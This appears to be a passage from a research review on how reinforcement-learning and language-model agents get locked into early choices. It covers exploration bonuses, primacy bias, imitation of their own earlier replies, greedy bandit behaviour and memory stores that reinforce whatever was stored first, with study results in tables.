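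Post-exploration helped in all three grid worlds tested. After 200,000 steps in a world with four connected rooms, agents without it had spent most of their time near the start and had barely entered the last room, while agents with it had thoroughly explored three rooms and were moving into the fourth. The extra random actions counted toward the step total, so the gain did not come from additional practice.

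In two continuous control tasks, including one with a robot arm, agents with and without post-exploration performed about the same at the beginning and end of training, and post-exploration helped only in between. Yang and colleagues suggest that neither agent could reach its goals at first, and that both had found everything by the end. In tasks like these, post-exploration speeds up discovery, but agents without it don't stay stuck.

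Another approach is to make neglected options more attractive over time. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described Dyna, a family of programs that learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. *Chapter 10 Dyna-Q+*, a tutorial on a later variant, gives the reward that the program uses when it plans:

planning reward = expected reward + κ × √(time since the agent last tried this action here)

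The constant κ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the ant agent values a day on ants at 1 and a day on glaciers at 0.5, and κ is 0.1. It worked on ants yesterday, so ants have a bonus of 0.1 and a total of 1.1. Glaciers overtake ants after 36 days of neglect, when their bonus reaches 0.6. The agent then spends a day on glaciers, their bonus drops back, and it returns to ants for another five weeks. The day on glaciers is long enough for the agent to notice if they have become more interesting, but it won't change the agent's course if they haven't.

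Ecoffet and colleagues argued that bonuses that grow back would not solve detachment, because the agent could repeat the same cycle of discovery and loss forever. Their objection applies most strongly to an agent that has forgotten the route. A Dyna agent can use its model of the environment to plan a way back to a place that has become attractive again. Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, tested a related method in mazes with moveable barriers, where an agent that never rechecks an old route can't discover that it has opened.

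### Primacy bias

An agent can also gather all the experience it needs and still fail to learn from it. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found a primacy bias in neural networks, which can fit their earliest experience so closely that they learn poorly from later experience.

Many reinforcement-learning agents keep their past experience in a replay buffer and repeatedly train on samples from it. Nikishin and colleagues let an agent that controlled a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, then updated its network 100,000 times on them. They then trained it normally, but it had not recovered after almost a million more steps of experience.

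Nobody would train an agent like that in practice, so they also tested a milder case. An agent that updated its network nine times per step performed poorly. When they gave its replay buffer to an otherwise identical agent with a fresh network, the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The first agent's experience was good enough to learn from, so the fault was in its network.

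As a simple remedy, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to random values but kept the replay buffer. Performance dropped after each reset and usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Across a set of simulated robot tasks, resets raised the typical score of one algorithm from 501 to 656 and of another from 569 to 762. On 26 Atari games, they raised a third algorithm's score from 0.38 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 is human performance. Resets made little difference on tasks where the agent already did well, and also emptying the buffer made performance much worse.

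Later work has revised both the remedy and the diagnosis. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, pointed out that resets leave an imbalance in the buffer. Old experience has been there longer, so the agent has had more chances to train on it. If each step of experience triggers b random draws from the buffer, the expected number of times the agent trains on the experience from step t, by step N, is roughly

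b × ln(N / t)

Kang and colleagues trained their agent on 2,560 draws from its past experience per step. At that rate, an agent that has run for a million steps has trained on its thousandth experience about 17,700 times and on its 500,000th about 1,800 times. They made the agent sample old experience less often and added new layers to its network during training. On two tasks, this improved final scores by 53% and 27% over resets alone. They also set a minimum chance of sampling old experience, because letting that chance fall to zero could hurt performance.

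Researchers now often treat primacy bias as a form of plasticity loss, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms behind plasticity loss, including neurons that stop responding, and notes that the three don't always occur together. According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause is still unknown.

Language models can show something similar when reinforcement learning trains them to reason. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses "primacy bias" for a model's reliance on what it learned in its original training on text. The researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems and gave it 128 attempts at each problem in a harder test. The original model solved 68.8% of the problems at least once. Training on easy problems lowered this to 66.4%, while training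 on hard ones raised it slightly, to 69.9%. On another test, even training on hard problems slightly reduced the share solved. An agent built on such a model starts every run with this kind of bias as its default.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

Some reinforcement-learning agents set their own goals. One way to choose them is by learning progress, which is how quickly the agent is improving at each one. An agent that follows this rule should leave a goal once it has mastered it and spend little time on goals it can't improve at. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) mentions an early success from 2007, a robot dog that shifted its own focus to progressively harder situations.

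Learning progress can also serve directly as an intrinsic reward. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), an agent rewarded this way made meaningful progress in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while competing methods needed more than 40 million for similar scores. The reward shrank as the agent ran out of things to learn and rose sharply when the agent entered a new part of the game.

An agent that picks goals by measured progress should eventually move on from its early goals as it masters them, so permanent lock-in is less likely than under a rule that rewards success itself. But early luck could still decide which goals the agent practises. Suppose a robot arm tries two goals 20 times each. It pushes a block to a target twice in the first ten attempts and five times in the next ten, so its success rate rises by 30 percentage points. Stacking two blocks is harder, and a beginner succeeds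 only 2% of the time. In 67% of runs, the arm will fail all 20 stacking attempts and measure no progress. If it picks goals in proportion to measured progress, it will never try stacking again, even if another 50 attempts would have taught it how.

This is the hot stove effect applied to skills. The example follows from the selection rule, but there is little direct evidence of how often it happens in trained agents. Occasionally practising a random goal would reduce the risk. Practising pushing might also help, if it makes stacking easier.

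### Agents that change text instead of weights

Most of the agents in this research change their weights as they learn, whereas most language-model agents keep the same weights for a whole run and change only the text they read. Some of these problems therefore can't arise in the same way. For example, thirty days of work on ants won't damage the model's ability to write about glaciers, and its network can't overfit to the first day's work.

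Detachment probably carries over to language-model agents, because an agent can lose a written record just as a network can lose a skill. Suppose that on day three the ant agent finds a promising set of glacier measurements and makes a note to return to them. If a later summary drops the note, or retrieval never selects it, the agent has no reason to go back. An archive is also easier to keep for a language-model agent than for a game-playing one, since a list of unfinished ideas and the relevant files may be enough to resume the work. But restoring the agent's files to how they were on day three doesn't undo what it has since done in the outside world, such as sending an email.

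Derailment applies less closely to language-model agents, because designers don't usually make them take random actions. Ordinary mistakes could still have a similar effect on a long and delicate procedure. Novelty bonuses don't transfer directly either, because these agents usually receive no reward during a run. An operator can tell an agent to try something new, but the model then has to judge what is new from whatever its context contains.

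Cai and colleagues did something close to a reset when they cleared their agents' chat history but kept the files. One important difference is that a replay buffer records only what the agent observed and did, so a fresh network can draw its own conclusions, whereas a language-model agent's notes often contain conclusions already. If the ant agent wrote "glaciers: not worth pursuing" on day four, a copy with a cleared history will read that conclusion before it has looked into glaciers itself.

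## How does an agent's own recent history steer its next action?

A language model tends to continue the patterns in its context, so an agent's latest messages and actions can steer it even before it retrieves any stored notes. If the ant agent's last ten messages were about ants, the eleventh is more likely to be about ants too, even if its instructions don't favour that topic.

### Past replies as examples

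Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, an ability researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually supply the French. It was trained to predict how a text continues, and a list of translations continues with another translation.

An agent's record of its own work looks much like such a list, with situations each followed by a response. The format usually marks which text the model wrote, but not whether the responses were good.

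Repetition alone can strongly affect what a model writes next. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt, and the probability that the model would complete "Answer is" with "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the effect is stronger for sentences the model was already likely to produce. A model's own replies are usually sentences of this kind, so a mild default tendency could grow stronger during a run.

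In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked a model an open-ended question 50 times and picked one of its answers at random. They then showed the model that answer two or five times, presented as its own earlier reply, and asked the question 50 more times. The table gives the average number of differently worded answers out of 50 for one set of questions from real users.

| Model | No earlier reply | Two earlier replies | Five earlier replies |
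|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4 | 33.8 | 7.9 |

The answers generally became more similar in both meaning and wording. The earlier reply was picked at random from the model's own answers, so this is good evidence that an accidental first choice can shape later ones. But the question was the same each time, and a model might reasonably treat five identical answers as a sign that it should give that answer again. An agent that moves between projects rarely has such a clear pattern in its history.

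Nam and colleagues also asked models to take sides on 56 controversial claims. The models normally gave their less common answer less than 5% of the time. The rate rose to 18% when the user supported that answer, and to 28% when that answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply.

An early guess can also outlast the evidence against it. When a user explains a task bit by bit, the model has to guess the rest in its first reply. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes how such a guess can keep influencing the model after the user has given enough information to correct it. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that models stuck to their earlier reasoning about equally strongly whether it was good or bad.

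*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used a language model to classify 150 real conversations and found that the assistant relied too heavily on its past replies in only about 14% of turns. In one case, a user introduced a new location into a story and the assistant confused it with an earlier one.

### When errors lead to more errors

A long history might harm an agent just because it is long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate the effect of length from that of content. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model was given a word from the list and had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the history to make a chosen share of the model's past answers wrong, without changing the length.

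The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect at that point with an error-free history, so they could handle the length, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose.

Models that reason at length before answering did much better. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed about as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier history helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

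Reasoning may do less to protect an agent from the influence of its own history when the agent is choosing what to do. In the experiments by Nam and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason before each answer, but its answers still lost most of their variety. A model can work out a sum again without relying on its earlier answers, but when it decides what to write about next, it has no correct answer to check against.

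### Conversational inertia

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act in an environment. It uses "conversational inertia" to mean a model's tendency to imitate its own earlier responses instead of adapting to new feedback.

Part of the evidence comes from attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one. When a model produced the fifth token (a word or part of a word) of a reply, for example, it gave extra attention to tokens around the fifth position in its earlier replies, as if it were filling in a template. Attention to its own replies also grew as the history got longer, while attention to incoming messages stayed fairly stable. This evidence is correlational, so the attention pattern could accompany imitation without causing it.

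Wan and colleagues also changed how much history the agent could see. They compared four methods in eight environments, which included a maze, household tasks, online shopping and the number puzzle 2048:

- Full history keeps everything.
- A sliding window keeps the six most recent rounds, each made up of an observation and a response.
- Periodic clearing lets the history grow to 12 rounds, then cuts it to the latest one.
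- Clearing with a summary does the same but adds a written summary of the earlier rounds.

| Model | Full history | Sliding window | Periodic clearing | Clearing with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

These scores are averages across the eight environments. Periodic clearing beat the sliding window even though both gave the model about the same amount of history on average. One likely reason is that a sliding window always contains several recent replies to imitate, while each clearing leaves only one. Qwen averaged 68.9 when Wan and colleagues cut its history from 12 rounds to one, but 62.1 when they cut it to six. Its average also fell, to 62.2, when they cleared the history every two rounds, presumably because the agent kept losing information it needed.

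For all three models, clearing without a summary did at least as well on average as clearing with one, so Wan and colleagues conclude that summaries help mainly because the old replies disappear.

A summary can even make an agent's answers worse. In a web research task, agents that kept no recent rounds answered before the step limit in 64% of attempts with a summary and 29% without one. But those answers scored 37 with a summary and 56 without. Wan and colleagues suspect that errors in the summaries misled the agents. Keeping six recent rounds alongside the summary largely prevented this.

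Clearing an agent's history can also hurt its performance. GPT-4o-mini scored higher with its full history than with a cleared one on household tasks (62.0 against 54.5) and online shopping (45.5 against 39.8). An agent that clears its history can lose an early fact it needs much later.

Wan and colleagues also trained models to resist inertia:

1. At a given point in a task, the model proposes one action after reading a long history and another after reading only the recent part.
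2. The software carries out the long-history action, so the training data includes the repetitive situations that the model needs to learn to escape.
3. The researchers discard cases where the two actions are the same.
4. Training makes the short-history action more likely than the long-history one.

Nobody has to judge which action is better, because the method assumes that the short-history action contains less imitation. Training raised Qwen3-8B's average from 68.9 to 72.5 with periodic clearing, and from 54.4 to 59.0 with full history. Llama 3.1 8B barely changed, going from 59.2 to 59.8 with clearing and from 48.3 to 47.9 with full history.

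All three models are small, and small models often struggle with long texts, so some of the gain from clearing may have nothing to do with imitation. The agents also had assigned tasks, so the results don't show whether clearing would lead the ant agent to choose a new subject.

### Greedy choices and suffix failures

Bandit problems test whether a model keeps trying other options when its early results may have been unlucky. The prompt describes several options and lists the model's past choices and rewards, then the model chooses again.

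In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a choice of five buttons. One paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of 20 runs, each 500 rounds long, GPT-4 had a suffix failure, meaning that after some point it never chose the best button again. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, since someone pressing buttons at random would miss a particular one for 50 rounds in a row only about once in 70,000 tries.

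The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of how often it had chosen each button and each button's average reward. Without the summary, the same prompt failed. The summary saved GPT-4 some arithmetic, but it also replaced the list of past choices, which the model might have imitated. Either change could explain the improvement.

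In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of such failures in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and identified three problems.

The first is greediness, like that of the greedy learner described earlier. With ten options and 50 steps, the smallest model tried 40% of the options and the two larger ones tried 65%. They mostly stopped trying new options after about ten steps. Without step-by-step reasoning, all three tried only about 25%.

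Another problem is frequency bias, where a model repeats the most common action in its context even if that action earns little reward. Schmied and colleagues wrote artificial histories that repeated one action up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time and the largest only 14%, but the largest was still greedy, meaning it favored the action that had worked best so far. An essay-writing agent with frequency bias would keep writing about ants because most of its essays were about ants. A greedy agent would keep writing about ants because its best essay so far was about ants, and it would switch if an essay on another subject turned out better.

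Schmied and colleagues also found that a model often fails to act on its own correct reasoning. They asked the largest model to apply a standard rule called UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to rarely tried options. The model's reasoning identified the right option 87% of the time. Even then, it chose that option only 21% of the time and the best option it had already tried 58% of the time.

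When the researchers made the largest model try every option once at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB. The model could evidently use the information from those trials but had not gathered it on its own.

The same bias appears when there are too many options to list. In one task in *Failing to Explore* (2026), models searched for the highest point on a hidden curve. They often settled on an early peak and spent most of their remaining attempts near it.

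### What training does to exploration

Training can make a model try more options but also make it more likely to abandon the best one. Schmied and colleagues trained their smallest model on bandit problems with reinforcement learning, which increased the share of options it tried by 12 percentage points. An extra reward for untried options helped further.

*When Greedy Wins* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on similar problems and counted suffix failures over 64 runs of 300 steps. The untrained model had none. A version trained by reinforcement learning to imitate UCB gave up on the best option by the halfway point in six of the 64 runs, compared with three for UCB itself. The trained model still earned more on average than the untrained one (1.05 per step against 0.79), so comparing only average rewards would have hidden the failures.

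The trained model's reasoning shows how it could go wrong. If t is the total number of choices so far and n is the number of times the model has chosen a particular option, the two bonuses are

- UCB: C × √(ln t / n)
- formula in the trained model's reasoning: C × √(ln(n + 1) / n)

With C = 0.5, UCB gives an option that the model has tried twice a bonus of 0.70 after 50 choices and 0.84 after 300, and the bonus keeps growing until the model tries the option again. Under the trained model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.37 no matter how long the option goes untried. The model didn't follow this formula exactly, but when it deviated, it usually made the greedy choice.

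The researchers suggest that the model learned this because UCB itself becomes greedier as it gathers information. Late in a run, UCB nearly always picks the option with the best average, so a model trained to imitate it can match most of its choices by doing the same.

Training on ordinary tasks can reduce exploration too. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in simulated environments without giving them a task and measured how many of the important places, objects and situations they found. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of these before reinforcement learning on tasks and 18.8% after. This may be the most relevant result for an agent with no assigned goal, although the model is very small.

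### How one token can separate two runs

An agent can only imitate what is already in its context, and chance affects what gets there first. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how soon the text from runs of identical coding agents diverged. For one model at its usual settings, half of all pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token. At temperature 0, the median point of divergence was the 56th token.

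In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had to change how Django, a web framework, handles pages of results. Their first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other wrote "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program, while the second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

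A difference in wording changed the search command, which changed what the agent saw next. From then on, the two runs built on different evidence as well as different words. But one pair of runs can't show that the wording decided the outcome. To find out, researchers would have to fork the run at the 94th token and continue each version many times.

On many tasks, the same agent succeeds in some runs and fails in others. One coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

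### Do newer models still behave this way?

In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates in a simulated laboratory. The measurements were slightly noisy, so it made sense to repeat some of them, but each repeat left one fewer measurement for testing a new candidate.

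| Strategy | Share of measurements spent on repeats |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% |
| Simple scripted rules | 23–38% |

On this task, every model ended with a worse candidate than the scripted rules did. Unlike the others, Gemini 3.1 Pro often chose its winner too early, after a single lucky reading. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 repeated at least half of their measurements even when the researchers removed the noise, so caution about noise can't fully explain the repetition.

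Karim and Keon tried three aids on these three models. A tidy table of past results and an explanation of how the candidates' values worked each changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced repeats in all three models. Most candidates the models came up with themselves didn't work, and the laboratory rejected them. The models therefore seem to have repeated themselves largely because they ran out of promising ideas, not because they lost track of their results.

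This study doesn't show that an early choice locked in. A model that repeats most of its measurements in every run may do so by default. Karim and Keon also ran the models with reasoning off or set to the minimum, and the models may explore better when they can reason at length.

A larger or newer model doesn't necessarily explore better. In *TextBandit* (2025), Qwen3-4B chose the best option 89% of the time and the larger Qwen3-8B only 38%, although the test discouraged reasoning and the larger model kept trying to reason. Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026, lost more than half of its variety after five copies of an earlier reply.

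*Embo-Harness* (2026) used GPT-6 models to control robots and found that the models performed about as well, and finished faster, without their past observations. Recent models may need less history than designers usually give them, at least when the current view shows most of what matters. But the experiment removed past observations, whereas the evidence for imitation concerns models copying what they wrote or did earlier. A more direct test of imitation would put a current model in the same situation with two different records of its own earlier actions, let it reason fully, and compare what it does next.

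## How can stored memories strengthen whatever was stored first?

An operator who clears an agent's recent messages usually leaves its stored memory in place, so an early choice can still influence the agent through its notes. Following those notes can also produce more of them. If the ant agent retrieves a note about ants and follows it, it does another ant project and writes another ant note, leaving more ant notes for the next search to find.

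### How one note becomes many

One round of this loop might go as follows:

1. The ant agent finishes an essay on foraging and stores a note on what it did.
2. The next morning it plans to write about collective behaviour. The software compares that plan with every stored note and retrieves the closest matches, which include the foraging note.
3. The model reads the note and writes a similar essay, this time on nest building.
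4. It stores a note about the new essay, so the store now holds two notes on ants.

The loop works like the Pólya urn, where drawing a ball adds another of the same colour, but similarity search can make the loop stronger. Many systems retrieve a fixed number of notes. If that number is five, searching with a plan about ants can return nothing but ant notes once the store holds five of them, even if it also holds a thousand notes on other subjects. A vaguer query, such as "what should I do today?", would make the other notes more likely to appear, though the result would depend on how the software ranks them.

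### How retrieval leads to more retrieval

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town in which language-model agents go about their daily lives. The software ranks each agent's memories by

score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance is how close a memory's meaning is to the current situation. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each memory when it enters the store. Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of hours of game time since the software last retrieved the memory. The software rescales each score to between 0 and 1, adds the three together, and puts as many of the top-ranked memories into the prompt as will fit.

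Because h counts from the last retrieval, each retrieval makes another one more likely. Suppose the ant agent used this rule and wrote one note on ants and one on glaciers 30 days ago. It retrieved the ant note yesterday and has never retrieved the glacier note. Their recency values are 0.995^24 ≈ 0.89 and 0.995^720 ≈ 0.03. If the glacier note has the lowest recency in the store and the agent has just retrieved another note, rescaling turns these values into 0.88 and 0. The glacier note then ranks higher only if its combined score for importance and relevance exceeds the ant note's by more than 0.88. If h counted from the day the agent wrote each note, the two would have equal recency.

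The agents in the town also store reflections, which are conclusions drawn from their memories. Two or three times a day, the software gives the model an agent's 100 most recent records and asks it to suggest questions that could be answered from them. The software then retrieves memories relevant to those questions and stores the model's conclusions as new memories. One simulated resident, Klaus, had records of reading about gentrification and ended up with a memory that he was dedicated to research on it. Similarly, twenty notes about ants could lead to the memory "I am passionate about ants", and later searches would find both that memory and the notes.

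But reflection can also weaken the effect of repetition. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, Klaus chose the neighbour he ran into most often without reflections, but another researcher with them.

In Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, recall affects how long a memory survives, while the search itself goes by similarity. Their rule for a chatbot companion borrows a formula from research on human forgetting:

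R = e^(−t/S)

R is how much of the memory remains, t is the time since its last recall, and S is its strength. S starts at 1, and each recall adds 1 to S and resets t to zero. The system in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) uses the same rule with t in days and deletes any memory whose R falls below a threshold.

After seven days without use, a memory the agent has never recalled has an R of e^(−7), or about 0.001. One it has recalled five times has a strength of 6, so its R is e^(−7/6), or about 0.31. With a deletion threshold of 0.1, the first memory would last 2.3 days and the second 13.8. The ant agent could go almost two weeks without using an ant note it had recalled five times and still find it, while a new glacier note would be deleted within three days.

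Zhong and colleagues call their rule exploratory and highly simplified. The later system's tests didn't simulate the passage of time, so they don't show whether the rule narrows what an agent does.

### Do agents copy what they retrieve?

A retrieved note has no effect unless the model acts on it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver predicts a path for a self-driving car, and a third agent identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Each agent stored its past tasks and what it had done in them. For each new task, it retrieved one to four similar past tasks as examples.

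When a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, an agent's output usually resembled the retrieved output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents copied, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

A second experiment gives better evidence. AgentDriver retrieved the same past tasks, but with the correct paths in place of its own stored ones. It immediately performed better, so the errors in its records had been hurting its performance. When the agent stored everything it did, the gap in performance between using the correct paths and using its own grew over the run. This was due to error propagation, in which the agent copies old errors into new records and later retrieves those as well.

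The researchers then compared four policies for what to store. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent stored | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | Network agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting records | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Work that a check against the right answer approved | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

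EHRAgent did worse when it stored everything it had done, a total of 2,411 records, than with the 100 records it started with. Strict selection left it with 1,012 records and roughly tripled its accuracy compared with storing everything. The effect was much smaller for the network agent.

Strict selection keeps errors from spreading, but it doesn't stop self-reinforcement, because an agent that stores only good work will still retrieve and imitate that work. If the ant agent's essays are all accurate and well written, they will all pass the check, and the store will still fill up with essays about ants.

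### Could deletion favour early themes?

Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for deleting records:

- Periodic deletion removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved of late. For EHRAgent, this meant any record it had not retrieved during the last 200 tasks.
- History-based deletion removes records that tend to lead to poor results. It waits until the agent has used a record about five times, then deletes it if the average result is too low.
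- Combined deletion uses both tests. The published formula would delete only records that fail both, but the stores ended up smaller than under either rule alone, so the software apparently deleted records that failed either one.

These are the results for EHRAgent with strict selection:

| Deletion rule | Accuracy | Records at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 1,012 |
| Periodic | 39.0% | 302 |
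| History-based | 42.7% | 784 |
| Combined | 42.9% | 248 |

History-based deletion helped because some records looked relevant but were poor guides. However, it depends on a reliable judge. When a language model judged the network agent's results, the same rule lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

Periodic deletion reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests, but it could do more harm to an agent that chooses its own tasks. Xiong and colleagues gave their agents tasks from a fixed list, so past choices didn't affect which tasks came next. If the ant agent chooses to spend 200 steps on ants, it may never retrieve its glacier notes, and the rule would then delete them, which is a form of detachment. The rule would also delete many ant notes, because only a few of these near-identical notes can be retrieved into the context at a time, but some would survive.

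The rule favours the agent's current subjects, so it favours early ones only if the agent has stayed with them. If the ant agent had switched to glaciers in its second week, periodic deletion would eventually have removed its records about ants. Forgetting may even help when the change comes from outside. The researchers sorted the tasks into three groups of similar ones and gave the agents one group after another. Agents with combined deletion did about as well as they had on unsorted tasks. But the agents never went back to an earlier group, so the test couldn't show how much deleting that group's records would have hurt their performance.

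### Memory makes answers less varied

A single stored preference can narrow a model's answers even if the loop never repeats. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 test cases from preferences people expressed in real conversations with chatbots. Each case paired a history containing the preference with a question about the same kind of thing in a different situation. In one case, the user had praised the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny, and the test question was which musician should represent a country at a diplomatic event.

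Six models answered each question ten times in every condition. Another model then grouped the ten answers by whether a user would find them equivalent, and the researchers counted each group as one distinct answer. The number of distinct answers was 25.0% lower with memory than without it, averaged over five memory systems. All ten answers were equivalent in about a third of cases with memory, compared with about 6% without it.

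| What the model received | Change in distinct answers |
|---|---|
| The full conversation history | +1.8% |
| MemoryOS (recent and long-term memory in layers) | −16.5% |
| NaiveRAG (the most similar past conversations) | −17.1% |
| MemoryBank (conversations, summaries and a user portrait) | −28.6% |
| A-Mem (linked notes) | −28.7% |
| mem0 (short extracted facts) | −33.9% |

The full history contained the same preference but didn't make answers less varied on average. In the Metheny case, GPT-5.6 Luna named four different musicians both without memory and with the full history, and Metheny was never among them. With four of the memory systems it named him all ten times, and with MemoryOS nine times. This suggests that the answers narrowed because the memory systems picked out the preference and gave it to the model, not merely because the information was available.

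Adding unrelated conversations to the history weakened the effect. With A-Mem, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 1.39 fewer distinct answers per question than without memory when the history contained no unrelated conversations, and 0.54 fewer when it contained 100. Telling the model to give novel answers made little difference, and more reasoning tended to make GPT-6 Sol's answers slightly less varied.

The 25% figure applies to questions with many good answers, because Tan and colleagues kept only questions that drew varied answers without memory. Some users may also want suggestions that match their taste. Most importantly for lock-in, the histories were fixed, so the models' answers never became new memories. If the answers had been saved, a store with one mention of Metheny could soon have held eleven mentions.

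### When an agent rewrites its own lessons

Besides adding records, many memory systems have the model condense its experience into general lessons and keep revising them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that this can leave an agent worse off than if it had no memory.

In one experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote and revised lessons based on correct solutions to a set of visual puzzles. The set contained 33 puzzles that it could solve at least some of the time without memory. Its average success rate on them fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of revision. Bad source material can't explain the drop, because the lessons came from correct solutions to the same puzzles used in the test.

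The researchers also let stronger agents inspect, revise and delete their own memories however they liked. Their scores on new puzzles rose, then fell:

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Two of the four ended below their score without memory, and only Sonnet 5 ended above it. Comparing the final score with the peak somewhat exaggerates the decline, since the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

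Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the process caused the damage by giving GPT-5.4 the same experiences in the same order but restricting how it could update its memory.

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, and could see earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but didn't rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, and couldn't see earlier ones | 70.0% |
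| Kept the original records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

When the model could only add lessons, hiding earlier lessons while it wrote new ones raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. This is good evidence that existing entries can bias new ones, even if the agent never retrieves them for a task. If the ant agent has already noted that its best essays are about social insects, it may interpret a successful glacier essay as a lesson about swarms. But the experiment measured puzzle accuracy, so it doesn't show that an agent's choice of subject would narrow in the same way.

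When the puzzles all came from one family, the model's lessons still worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. In a simulated online shop, a single stored workflow made an agent keep clicking through to the next page of results when it should have bought something, and deleting that workflow improved its performance.

Not every growing memory collapses. Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) mainly tested whether similarity between notes gives early warning of decline, but they also ran several memory designs for 5,000 crafting tasks (*Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*). Three designs with a size limit showed no sudden collapse. The design that failed kept everything and put it all in the prompt. With GPT-5.4-mini, its success rate fell to zero once the memory exceeded the model's input limit. The researchers ran the tasks in only one order, so they could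 have missed a gradual decline in the other designs.

### When the facts change

If rewriting loses information, an obvious alternative is an append-only memory, which adds entries but never changes or removes them. However, old entries then remain after they stop being true. *MoM* (2026) gives the example of a runner who asks for their best time over five kilometres. An early entry states it plainly as 27:12, while a later one mentions the new best time, 25:50, only in passing. The early entry matches the question better, so the software typically retrieves the outdated time. This happens because of how the runner worded the entries, and different wording could as easily have favoured the newer one.

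An agent that retrieves both the old and new values of a fact may still fail to use the new one. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents sometimes averaged the two values, asked the user or chose the old one, because nothing indicated which was newer. For facts that change, the paper recommends memories that overwrite old values.

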